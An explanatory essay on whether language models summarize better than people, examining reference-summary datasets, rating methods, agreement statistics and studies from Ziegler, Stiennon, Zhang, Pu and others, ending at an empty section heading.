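# Do language models write better summaries than people?

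## What does it mean to say that a model's summary matches a human's?

Automatic summarization is the use of a computer program to produce a shorter version of a text that keeps its main content. Until about 2020, researchers mostly built programs for this one task and trained them on large collections of documents paired with human-written summaries. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, doesn't need this specialized training. It learns to predict text from a vast quantity of writing and can summarize a document when a user asks. In several studies, raters have preferred these models' summaries to human ones, and some researchers have concluded that the problem is largely solved. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) dispute that view in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, using tests of five models from early 2026. Much of the dispute depends on what people mean by "matches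 a human".

### Which human?

The weakest version of the claim is that raters prefer a model's summary to a reference summary, the human-written summary that a dataset supplies for each document. Reference summaries were often written for other purposes. CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news articles, uses the bullet-point highlights that ran with each article on the two outlets' websites. XSum uses the sentence a BBC journalist wrote to introduce each story. TL;DR (short for "too long; didn't read") pairs posts from the discussion site Reddit with the summaries their posters added. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that people preferred their model's summaries to the human ones in TL;DR, so the model was being compared with Reddit users who had condensed their own posts to a line or two.

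A summary called a "reference" can be good or bad, though. Some that Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues used are the official summaries of EU legislation, a much higher standard than a Reddit postscript.

The claim is stronger when raters judge a model's summaries to be as good as commissioned ones, which people are paid to write for the study, following its instructions. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, hired six freelance writers to summarize news articles in about 50 words each, as if for a newsletter. They paid $4 an article, for what a pilot study suggested was 12 to 15 minutes' work. Raters found the freelancers' summaries and those of an early instruction-following version of GPT-3 about equally good. But "human level" varies even among commissioned summaries. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues commissioned theirs from 81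 crowd workers, who had up to two hours per document and were allowed to look things up. The documents were also harder, and included long stretches of serialized fiction.

The strongest claim is that a model's summary is better than one by a specialist in the field, such as a cardiologist's summary of a drug trial or a lawyer's summary of a court judgment. Comparisons with freelance news writers or Reddit posters don't support this claim. To test it, researchers need specialists who write under reasonable conditions and evaluators who know enough to notice errors such as a wrong dose.

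### What raters score

An invented news story is enough to show what raters look for.

> Marlby council voted on Tuesday to close the town's swimming pool. Seven councillors backed the closure and four opposed it. The pool lost £90,000 last year, and its roof needs repairs that would cost £400,000. It will shut on 30 June. Swimmers will then have to travel nine miles to the nearest pool, in Ostwick.

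Here are two summaries of it.

> Summary A: Marlby council voted on Tuesday to close the town's swimming pool. Seven councillors backed the closure and four opposed it. The pool will shut on 30 June.

> Summary B: Marlby's councillors, faced with a £400,000 repair bill, have agreed unanimously to shut the town's pool, which opened in 1974. The next nearest pool is nine miles away.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the source document supports everything in the summary. Summary A is entirely faithful. Summary B has two unsupported statements, which researchers call hallucinations. "Unanimously" is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the seven-to-four vote. "Opened in 1974" is an extrinsic hallucination because nothing in the article supports or contradicts the date. These definitions follow *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022). The terms come from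 *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which defines intrinsic hallucination slightly more broadly, as any statement that misrepresents material in the source. For example, one summary called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when the article described him only as a likely candidate. Under both definitions, a paraphrase or an inference that the document supports is not a hallucination.

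The date of 1974 might be right. Maynez and colleagues call a true addition a factual hallucination, and they argue that such additions are acceptable if they improve the summary, since a good sports report, for example, draws on knowledge of the game. They also concede that the field has no consensus on this. The choice of rule affects any comparison with people, because a journalist who adds a correct year from memory loses marks if only the source counts as evidence. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues were more lenient. Their raters checked each claim against the source first, but could use outside references for general knowledge that the source assumes. Their "faithfulness" scores therefore don't measure quite the same thing as scores from a study that allows only the source.

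Informativeness is how much of the important content a summary conveys. Summary A includes the date of closure and the split in the vote, while Summary B includes the repair bill and the nine-mile trip. A local swimmer and a student of council politics could reasonably disagree about which is more informative, and raters also disagree about such cases.

Coherence is how well the sentences fit together as one text. Summary A has a coherence problem, although each of its sentences is fine on its own. Its last sentence begins with "It", which clearly meant the pool in the article. In the summary, the word follows a sentence about the closure, so at first it seems to refer to the closure. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) scores coherence separately from fluency, which is the quality of individual sentences. Zhang and colleagues dropped the fluency score because almost everything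 the language models produced was fluent.

A summary is concise if it has no repetition or padding. If Summary A added that the pool would no longer be open after it closed, it would lose marks only for conciseness.

Studies divide these qualities differently and give them different names. Fabbri and colleagues call faithfulness "consistency", while Stiennon and colleagues call it "accuracy". The "relevance" score in *SummEval* combines informativeness with conciseness, since raters had to mark a summary down for including unnecessary information as well as for omitting important information.

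The two summaries also differ in how much they copy. Summary A is extractive, meaning it takes its wording from the source, while Summary B is abstractive, meaning it rephrases, and only 12 of its 29 words appear in the article. Most real summaries fall somewhere in between. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 92% of the words in the model's summaries also appeared in the article, compared with 81% for the freelancers. The difference was clearer in the length of the copied runs of consecutive words, which averaged about 12 words for the model and about 2 for the freelancers.

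Summaries made of sentences copied from the article are usually faithful to it, but they can be incoherent. Expert raters in *SummEval* gave the extractive programs, which copy sentences this way, 4.97 or more out of 5 for consistency. Three programs that picked sentences from across the article got 3.2 to 3.7 for coherence. Lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences, got 4.16, presumably because those sentences already followed one another in the article.

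### How raters judge

The most common method is to score each quality from 1 to 5, usually with a description attached to some of the numbers. Under the guidelines that Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues gave their raters, a summary gets 3 for faithfulness if one or two of its statements are imprecise or weakly supported, and 1 if it has multiple false or unverifiable claims. Summary B has two bad statements. One rater might call that "one or two" and another might call it "multiple", so their scores would differ by two points even though they agreed on the facts. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by asking raters for a yes or no on faithfulness, under which Summary B would fail.

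In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees the source and two summaries, without knowing where either came from, and picks the better one. Some studies also let the rater call them equally good. Raters usually give one overall preference rather than separate scores for content and style. This is quick, and many people find it easier than scoring coherence, but it doesn't show why they chose one summary over the other. A rater who picks Summary B may value the repair bill, or may just like the sentence and not have noticed the vote. Zhang and colleagues therefore also asked their raters which summary contained more facts.

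Raters can also rank several summaries at once. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues showed each rater six summaries of the same document, five written by models and one by a person, and asked them to rank the summaries from worst to best with no ties. The raters did not know that a person had written one of them.

Counting content units removes most of the rater's judgement. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) broke each reference summary into its smallest separate facts. Raters decided only whether each fact was present in the summary being tested, and the score was the share of facts present. Suppose the reference for the Marlby story is "Marlby will close its loss-making pool on 30 June after a 7–4 council vote." It contains five facts: the pool will close, it will do so on 30 June, it makes a loss, the council voted for the closure, and the vote was seven to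 four. Summary A has all of these except the loss, so it scores 0.8. Summary B has only the closure and the council's decision, so it scores 0.4.

Summary B gets no credit for the repair bill, because the reference omits it, and loses no points for the invented 1974. The score therefore depends on the quality of the reference and measures only coverage. A summary could also score higher just by being longer and so including more facts. To counter that, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues have a second version, which multiplies the score by e^((1 − s/r)/a) whenever the summary is longer than the reference. Here s is the length of the summary in words, r is the length of the reference, and a sets how severe the penalty is.

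The scoring method can reverse the result. When Liu, Fabbri and colleagues compared four systems on the same news articles, GPT-3 ranked first on 1-to-5 ratings of how well a summary covered the article, but last on the count of content units.

### Win rates and agreement

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one system's summary to another's, counting each tie as half a win. If raters make ten comparisons and choose the model five times, the human three times and neither twice, the model's win rate is (5 + 1)/10 = 0.6 and the human's is 0.4.

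Rankings yield win rates too. Suppose three raters put a human summary H and two models' summaries, M and N, in these orders, best first:

- Rater 1: H, M, N
- Rater 2: M, H, N
- Rater 3: H, N, M

Two of the three raters put H above M, so the human's win rate against M is 0.67. All three put H above N, so the win rate against N is 1.00. Win rate doesn't measure how much better a summary is, so one that is slightly better every time gets the same 1.00 as one that is far better every time.

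A win rate of 0.5 may mean that raters could see no difference between the summaries, or that half of them reliably favoured the model and half reliably favoured the human. The study with freelance writers looks more like the second case, because Zhang and colleagues found that individual raters had consistent preferences that roughly cancelled out.

This is why studies report how far their raters agree. A plain percentage is a poor guide, since two people who flip coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a coefficient for two raters, corrects for that:

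kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each judge ten pairs of summaries. Both choose the model's summary on five pairs, both choose the human's on three, and they split on the other two. Observed agreement is 0.8. Each rater chose the model six times in ten, so by chance they would agree 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 of the time. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. Now suppose each rater chose the model nine times in ten, and they still split on two pairs. Observed agreement is still 0.8, but chance agreement rises to 0.82. Kappa falls to about −0.1 because the raters agree slightly less often than they would by chance, given how often each chose the model.

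Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the first set of ten pairs, alpha is 0.60. Researchers in this field tend to use alpha because it handles any number of raters and because, on a 1-to-5 scale, it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. For both coefficients, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance.

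Agreement between raters varies widely across summarization studies. Zhang and colleagues report an alpha of 0.32 for judgments of which summary has more facts and 0.07 for overall preference, which is barely above chance. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues reached about 0.76 with content units, while workers from the same pool reached only 0.22 to 0.35 when they gave 1-to-5 scores. The three experts in *SummEval* began at 0.41 and rose to 0.71 after a second round, but they could see one another's scores in that round, so some of the gain may be deference. Stiennon and colleagues report that their raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, which would be a kappa of about 0.54 if both sides picked each option equally often. A high coefficient shows only that raters apply the same standard, which may be a bad one.

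### Why the preferences matter beyond the test

Raters' choices are also used to train the models. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries and used them to train a reward model, a second program that scores each summary so that the gap between two scores predicts which summary people will choose. They then trained the summarizer to earn higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behavior. Developers have since trained general-purpose models on human preferences in much the same way. This training reinforces whatever raters reliably like, whether or not it makes a summary better. In an earlier project of this kind, raters liked summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. The reward model can also distort people's preferences. When raters improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version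 76% of the time, but the reward model gave it the higher score only 63% of the time. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized hard against an early reward model, its predictions eventually became the opposite of what people preferred. Oversight is difficult because people mostly want summaries of things they have not read, so they are badly placed to catch the error themselves. Another round of preference ratings may not catch it either because, as Liu, Fabbri and colleagues warn, models tuned on human feedback may simply have been fitted to their raters' tastes.

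## Which studies found that raters prefer the model's summary?

The claim that raters prefer the model's summary rests largely on three papers, two from OpenAI in 2019 and 2020 and one from Peking University in 2023. Their models are long out of date, so the win rates don't apply to current models. The test conditions still matter, because all three teams used reference summaries as the human-written ones, and something other than good summarizing may have helped the model each time.

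### GPT-2 and the copied sentences, 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed raters a news article or a Reddit post with four candidate summaries and asked them to pick the best one. The raters came from Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The team used about 60,000 of these choices to train a reward model, then tuned GPT-2 to score well on it. They kept collecting choices during training and retrained the reward model 19 times so that it kept up with GPT-2's changing output.

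The raters' short instructions described a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. They described a summary as bad if it included information that wasn't in the text, but they didn't discourage copying from the text.

For the final test, the team took 1,024 items from each dataset for every pair of systems and gave each item to three raters. A system won an item if at least two raters chose it. The table shows the share of items that the first-named system won. "Imitation-trained" GPT-2 was trained in the ordinary way, to reproduce the reference summaries.

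| Comparison | TL;DR | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model over references | 96% | 84% |
| Lead-3 over references | 97% | 89% |
| Tuned model over lead-3 | 45% | 40% |
| Tuned model over untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| Tuned model over imitation-trained GPT-2 | 97% | 80% |

Taken alone, the top row looks like a rout of the human writers. But lead-3, which just copies the first three sentences, beat them by slightly more, and it beat the tuned model too. (The figures for lead-3 over the references are the same, on both datasets, as those that Ziegler and colleagues give for lead-3 over imitation-trained GPT-2. That could be coincidence or a copying slip. Their discussion confirms the direction, at least: raters strongly preferred lead-3 to the references.)

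Majority voting also makes a lead look bigger. If each rater independently prefers the model with probability p, the model wins a three-person vote with probability 3p² − 2p³. Winning 96% of items then corresponds to about 88% of individual choices, and 84% to about 75%. These lower figures are still large leads, and they are fairer to compare with studies that count single judgments.

After tuning, the model copied whole sentences 98% of the time on news and 71% of the time on Reddit posts, whereas only 1% to 3% of the sentences in the reference summaries came straight from the source. It varied where it copied from, though. On news it began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". Untuned GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so the model may not have learned this from the raters.

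One reason raters would prefer copied sentences is that GPT-2 was bad at paraphrasing. It often swapped names or combined separate sentences into something false. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset, the tuned model's were accurate in 26 cases on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for imitation-trained GPT-2 and 6 on each for untuned GPT-2. Raters who picked a copied sentence over a garbled paraphrase were following the instructions, and a model trained on those choices would learn to copy.

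This doesn't explain why raters also chose copied sentences over summaries that people had written. In *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's blog post about the project, the researchers disagreed with their raters and said the human-written summaries were accurate and conveyed the overall message better. They suspected that raters favored copied sentences because they could confirm in seconds that a sentence appeared in the article, while checking a paraphrase meant reading the article properly. This habit was hard to catch because training needed answers within about half an hour, and by the time anyone identified a careless rater, some of that person's choices had already gone into the reward model.

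The agreement figures loosely fit this account. With four summaries to choose from, two people picking at random would agree 25% of the time. On a sample of Reddit posts, two researchers agreed 61% of the time and two raters 46%, but a researcher and a rater agreed only 38% of the time, with a margin of about five points. The raters seem to have shared a standard that differed somewhat from the researchers' standard.

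Ziegler and colleagues called the 96% worrisome. They also warned that the raters in the final test came from the same pool as the raters whose choices were used to train the model, so a high score shows that the model learned what those people would pick, but not whether they picked well.

### Reddit posts again, with trained raters, 2020

Several of the same researchers tried again a year later. Stiennon and colleagues used models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 774 million for GPT-2. They started with models already trained to imitate the Reddit references, then repeated three steps.

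They first collected pairs of summaries of the same post, some from models and some from the references, and asked raters which was better. They then trained a reward model to give each summary a score r, such that

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean an even chance. If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that raters prefer A is 73%, and with two points it is 88%. In the third step they trained the summarizer to maximize

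r − β × log(p_new / p_old)

where p_new is the probability that the summarizer now gives to the summary it has written, and p_old is the probability that it gave before this training began. The second term is the penalty for drifting. With β at 0.05, the value in the main runs, a summary that has become 100 times more probable loses about 0.23 points. Without the penalty, the summarizer could wander off to odd texts that the reward model happens to overrate.

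The team made a bigger change to how it handled its raters. According to OpenAI's blog post *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so working faster no longer earned them more. New raters practised on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately saw what the researchers had chosen and why. Stiennon and colleagues kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later let the weakest go. The researchers also answered raters' questions in a chat room and held video calls to discuss disagreements.

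Raters also wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post. This let them notice vagueness that people often miss when they already know the story.

The raters came to judge as the researchers did. They agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). That answers the worry about careless copy-spotting. It also means that the "human preference" in this study is that of people whom OpenAI selected and coached to apply its own idea of a good summary, which gave most weight to capturing the essence of the post, then to clarity and accuracy. Ordinary Reddit readers might have different priorities.

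Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model's 70% of the time. For an imitation-trained model ten times the size of the smaller one, the figure was only 43%. The references came from Reddit, but the team had removed any shorter than 24 tokens or longer than 48 (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the removed ones tended to be poorer. About two-thirds of the posts were about relationships, so this was a narrow test of summarizing.

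### How much of the lead was length?

The models in the 2020 study wrote longer summaries than the Reddit users, usually close to the 48-token limit, because raters tended to prefer longer summaries. The 70% preference for the model's summaries might therefore partly reflect their length.

Stiennon and colleagues corrected for this with a logistic regression, a standard way of estimating how several factors affect a yes-or-no outcome. They fitted it to their comparisons with two kinds of information: which system wrote each summary, and the ratio of the two lengths. In outline,

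log-odds that raters prefer A to B = (quality of A's system − quality of B's system) + b × log(length of A / length of B)

The regression uses all the comparisons to estimate b, the effect of length on preference. When the two summaries are the same length, the last term is zero and the remaining terms give the expected preference. OpenAI reports that this adjustment lowered the preference for the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries from 70% to 65%. Length therefore accounts for about a quarter of the model's margin over an even split. The model also did better than the references at each length the team examined, so the result is hard to attribute entirely to length.

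Whether the length correction is fair depends on what the summary is for. Extra length is a drawback for a reader who wants the gist at a glance, and even 65% may be too high for that purpose. The uncorrected 70% is a closer estimate for someone who will read up to 48 tokens anyway, since they have no reason to penalize a writer who uses them well. The correction also can't separate the effect of extra words from the effect of the facts they carry.

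Raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7, and their scores suggest that the facts mattered to them. The tuned models scored higher than the imitation-trained ones on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, with the widest gap on coverage. The larger tuned model's summaries got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the reference summaries and 20% for the imitation-trained model of the same size.

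Despite this result, OpenAI wrote that its models had probably not reached human level, because the references weren't the best summaries people could write. It also noted that the models still produced inaccurate summaries. Because of the cost, the team never paid people to write a large set of good summaries, either to train another model for comparison or to compare directly with its model's summaries. As in 2019, OpenAI's own raters made both the choices used in training and the final judgments. This overlap matters less here than it did in 2019, because the raters' standard was now close to the researchers' own. On the comparisons behind the main result, raters agreed with researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with one another.

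### From Reddit to news

The team then had its Reddit-tuned models summarize CNN/DailyMail news articles without further training. Raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7. T5 in this table is a Google model trained on CNN/DailyMail's reference summaries.

| Summary | Average length (characters) | Average score | Gain per 100 extra characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |
| T5 | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 |
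| References | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| Tuned 6.7-billion-parameter model | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |

The tuned model scored slightly below the references, with summaries little more than half as long. OpenAI adds that the model scored higher once length was controlled, but this depends on which summaries are adjusted. If the model's summaries were lengthened to the references' 314 characters, and their scores kept rising with length at the same rate, they would score about 6.5. This is a long extrapolation, because hardly any of them were near that length. If the references were instead shortened to the model's 175 characters, the relationship between their own length and scores implies a score of about 5.35, still slightly above the model. These results show at most that the two were about level.

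Raters again preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries, and this time length explains only part of the preference. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that lead-3 would have scored 5.68 at the references' length, still slightly higher than the references. The researchers had blamed the raters for a similar result in 2019, but after reading through the judgments in 2020, they agreed with the raters. Raters had scored lead-3 at least three points higher than the reference in 20 of 143 cases. In 13 of those, the reference left out a key point, often because it was written for readers who had seen the headline, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article.

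On Reddit posts, the 2019 raters preferred lead-3, which copies the first three sentences, to the poster's own summary 97% of the time, but simple copying did badly with the 2020 raters. The datasets were filtered differently, but the most likely reason for the reversal is the raters' training. On news articles, both groups of raters preferred copying, so careless rating can't be the whole explanation there.

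### GPT-3 against older programs, 2022

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, found that people overwhelmingly preferred GPT-3's prompted news summaries over those of two other models. These were BRIO, then the leading program trained on reference summaries of news articles, and T0, a general model whose training had included standard summarization datasets. Researchers often cite this result alongside the OpenAI ones, but the study's comparison included no human-written summaries.

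The team took 100 recent articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC. For each article, three crowd workers picked their favourite and least favourite of the three summaries, with ties allowed. The team didn't define quality for them and only suggested that they choose what they would like to see while browsing the web. The study is a useful complement to OpenAI's because these workers were much closer to ordinary readers than OpenAI's coached contractors.

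This is indirect evidence about human writers. BRIO had learned to imitate human-written reference summaries, so GPT-3's win over BRIO suggests that raters might also prefer GPT-3 to the references. But BRIO's summaries could be better or worse than the references it imitated. T5 had outscored its own references in 2020, while the version of BRIO for BBC articles produced obviously broken output for about 30% of them, which the researchers tried to repair before the test. GPT-3's one-sentence BBC summaries were also longer than BRIO's, at about 28 words compared with 20.

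Goyal and colleagues used references for automatic scoring. On ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference, GPT-3 scored about seven points below the older programs, even though human judges had preferred its summaries to theirs. The judges' preference therefore wasn't due to a resemblance to the references.

### "Summarization is (Almost) Dead", 2023

*Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023) found that raters preferred the models' summaries to human ones. The study tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five tasks: summarizing single news stories, groups of news stories, dialogue and computer code, and summarizing English news in Chinese. Each task had 50 items, all from after September 2021, when the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the answers.

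Two graduate students judged the summaries for each task. For code, the students studied computer science and knew the programming language. For each item, they compared all the summaries in pairs: those of the three GPT models, the human reference, and those of one or two older programs built for the task. All three GPT models beat the human references on all five tasks. Unlike OpenAI's contractors, these raters had not helped train the models they judged.

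The raters agreed reasonably well, with a kappa of 0.558, but that figure pools all 15 pairings of the six systems. Only three of those pairings compare a GPT model with the human reference, and others compare GPT-4 with a much weaker program, where agreement was presumably easy. The pooled kappa therefore doesn't show how well the raters agreed on the comparison the paper is known for. The sample of fifty items is also small. Even if raters had no preference between two systems, a win rate anywhere from about 36% to 64% would be unsurprising. The results are consistent across models and tasks, so luck is an unlikely explanation overall, but I would not rely on any single win rate.

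Pu and colleagues based their conclusion about the field on a sample of 100 summarization papers from four leading conferences over three years. About 70% of the papers proposed a new method and tested it on standard datasets. Pu and colleagues argued that this kind of work no longer has much point. They acknowledged that their title, "Summarization is (Almost) Dead", was provocative, and they listed work still worth doing, including better datasets, longer documents, less-studied languages and summaries tailored to a particular reader.

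Both this study and the 2022 one found that general models beat programs built for a particular dataset, which is enough to support the claim that building such programs has become pointless. The claim that models now summarize better than people needs different evidence, because it depends on who wrote the human summaries.

The human summaries were mostly written by the same kind of people as those in the older datasets. The team collected its news references in the same way and from the same sources, such as the Daily Mail's website. One human summary reproduced in the paper consists of three headlines separated by semicolons. The team also counted more unsupported sentences in the human summaries than in GPT-4's on four of the five tasks.

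The Chinese reference summaries were translated, not written from the English articles. The team ran the English references from the single-news task through Google Translate and had a graduate student in linguistics correct the result. Raters who preferred GPT-4's Chinese summaries may have been reacting to the stiffness of a corrected machine translation. Any fact missing from the English references was also missing from the Chinese ones, so the five tasks contain only four independent sets of human summaries.

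Pu and colleagues say that human experts will have to write future reference summaries. They also cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which the model only matched freelance writers.

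## How much of the models' lead comes from weak human references?

On news articles, most of the models' lead comes from weak human references. Zhang and colleagues compared one model's summaries with the references supplied with CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and with new summaries by hired writers. The model beat the references by a wide margin but did about as well as the hired writers. The references were easy to beat because of how researchers had compiled them.

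### Bullets joined into a paragraph

CNN/DailyMail began as a reading test for computers. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) describes a way to make a very large number of comprehension questions automatically. Stories on the two outlets' websites came with a few highlight bullets. A script hid one of the names in a bullet, and a program had to fill the gap after reading the story. This produced over a million questions, according to *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (Chen, Bolton and Manning, 2016).

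Researchers who wanted to train summarizers had a different problem, because the summaries in the collections they were using were only one sentence long. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) describes a small change to the script that fixed this. The script now put each story's bullets back in their original order and treated each bullet as a sentence, and the resulting paragraph became the reference summary.

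This procedure doesn't ensure that each bullet follows from the one before. Zhang and colleagues give an example from a Daily Mail article about a pink Hermes handbag on sale for £140,000. The reference begins with a "rare tote", describes its merits as an investment, and ends by naming two celebrities who are fans of Hermes. It doesn't mention the brand before then, so a reader has to guess how Hermes is connected to the tote. It also leaves out the price. None of this would have been a problem for someone who had just read the headline and was about to read the article.

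For the same article, a freelance writer's summary and the model's both give the brand, the price and the rubies on the bag. The model's is inelegant, with two of its three sentences starting by saying what "the article" discusses, but it is plainly better than the reference bullets. OpenAI's trained raters had preferred even an article's first three sentences to references of this kind.

### An opening sentence cut from its article

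*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, a dataset designed for summarization. The team wanted a dataset on which copying sentences would not work, so they chose one-sentence summaries that answer the question "What is the article about?" Many BBC web stories open with a sentence that does roughly this, usually written by the story's author. The page's code labels that sentence, so a script could find it. The team collected 226,711 archived stories from 2010 to 2017, removed the opening sentence from each, and used it as the summary of the rest. The summaries average 23 words and the documents 431.

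Narayan and colleagues wanted to show that the dataset discouraged copying, so they counted how much of each reference was new. About 36% of the words in XSum's references don't occur in the document, compared with 17% for both CNN and the Daily Mail. For pairs of consecutive words, the figures are 83% for XSum and 54% for the other two. The team took this as a sign of paraphrase and synthesis. Some of it surely is, but the count also includes words that are new because the journalist stated a fact only in the opening sentence, which the script removed from the document.

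Their own example shows what the cut does to an article. The reference reports that a man and a child died when a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The remaining text begins by placing "the incident" on a beach near Lisbon, without explaining what the incident was. A patient reader can work it out, because later paragraphs mention the two deaths and a small plane on the sand. In other articles, the fact is missing entirely. One reference dates a London mayoral election to 2016, but the year appears nowhere in the rest of the article because the journalist had no reason to repeat it.

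CNN/DailyMail's references should therefore be incoherent but mostly faithful, while XSum's should read well but contain claims that the source articles don't support.

### Unsupported claims in three-quarters of XSum's references

To measure the second problem, Maynez and colleagues took 500 articles from XSum's test set and trained annotators to mark any words in a summary that the article didn't support. Three annotators checked each article's reference summary and the summaries of it by four programs of the time. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common.

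Even under this cautious rule, 76.9% of the references contained a hallucination. An extrinsic one (an unsupported addition) appeared in 73.1%, an intrinsic one (a misrepresentation of the article) in 7.4%, and both in a few. Among the four programs, one of which called Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative, "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", the share of summaries with a hallucination ranged from 73.1% to 79.3%. By this measure, the BBC journalists who wrote the references were about as unfaithful as the programs.

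The journalists do better in the breakdown. The programs misrepresented the article in 17% to 20% of their summaries, more than twice the journalists' rate, and some of the journalists' lapses were harmless. Maynez and colleagues give the example of an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting the two. A reporter who then writes "President Obama" is adding common knowledge that the article doesn't state.

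The team also had annotators look up whether the programs' unsupported statements were true, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were false. They presumed the references were factual, which is reasonable since the reporter knew the story, but they didn't check. The 76.9% therefore mostly measures how often a true sentence loses its support when someone removes it from its article, not how often BBC journalists make errors.

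An automatic check gave similar results. Maynez and colleagues trained a classifier to label whether a summary agreed with its article, conflicted with it or did neither. It labeled 47% of the references as neither, a larger share than for any of the four programs, and 20.0% as conflicting. Each program had between 20.4% and 33.0% of its summaries labeled as conflicting. Maynez and colleagues warn that the classifier was trained on pairs of single sentences and was not ideal for whole articles.

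None of this helps the reference in a test of faithfulness, though, if raters have only the cut-down article to check it against.

### References against ten language models

In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues had reference summaries and model summaries scored in the same way. They sampled 100 articles from each dataset and collected summaries from ten language models, testing some of the models in two ways. In one, the model got only an instruction to summarize the article, in three sentences for CNN/DailyMail or one for XSum. In the other, it first saw five example articles with their reference summaries. Three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, scored each summary. They judged whether it was faithful and rated it from 1 to 5 for coherence and for relevance, which here means covering the important content and little else.

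Instruct Davinci in the table is the instruction-following version of GPT-3 whose summaries were later compared with those of the freelance writers. Pegasus, like BRIO, is an older model trained on the datasets' reference summaries.

| Summaries | CNN/DailyMail: faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance | XSum: faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
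| Instruct Davinci, instruction only | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Instruct Davinci, five examples | 0.98 | 4.13 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 4.83 | 4.33 |
| Pegasus | 0.97 | 3.93 | 4.38 | 0.57 | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| BRIO | 0.94 | 3.94 | 4.40 | 0.58 | 4.68 | 3.89 |

The references fail much as their construction would predict. On CNN/DailyMail their weakest point against the models is coherence. On XSum they read well enough, but raters found only 37% of them faithful. (The trained annotators in the earlier study had passed just 23%, under a rule that made it harder to fail. The samples were different, but the crowd workers may also have let some unsupported details through.)

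These references were easy to beat. Of the 18 model set-ups that Zhang and colleagues scored on CNN/DailyMail, 13 did better than the references on all three qualities, as did 12 of the 17 on XSum. One of the 13 was Ada, the smallest instruction-following model in the test, with an estimated 350 million parameters. Because most set-ups beat the references, doing so is weak evidence that a model summarizes well.

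When Instruct Davinci was given five XSum references as examples, its faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.77, while its coherence rose from 4.41 to 4.83. On CNN/DailyMail, adding five examples made almost no difference. The model probably imitated the XSum references, which read smoothly but include details that the article lacks. Journalists can add such details because they know the story, but the model had only the article and whatever it retained from training, so its added details were guesses.

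Pegasus and BRIO were trained on far more than five of these references. Their faithfulness was 0.97 and 0.94 on CNN/DailyMail but only 0.57 and 0.58 on XSum. This may help explain the 2022 finding that people preferred GPT-3's summaries to BRIO's. Zhang and colleagues point out that programs like BRIO might have done much better if trained on good summaries. Weak references may therefore have made the new models look better both in tests that compared them with the references and in tests that compared them with programs trained on the references.

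They also distorted automatic scoring. ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE, rewards a summary for sharing long sequences of words with the reference. Zhang and colleagues compared its ranking of the systems with the human ranking, using Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. On CNN/DailyMail, tau between ROUGE-L and human scores for relevance was 0.72, high enough to make ROUGE-L a useful guide to relevance. On XSum, tau between ROUGE-L and human scores for faithfulness was −0.27, so systems whose summaries were more like the references had a weak tendency to be less faithful. Recalculating ROUGE-L for XSum with freelancers' summaries as the references made the correlation much more positive.

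### The same model against hired writers

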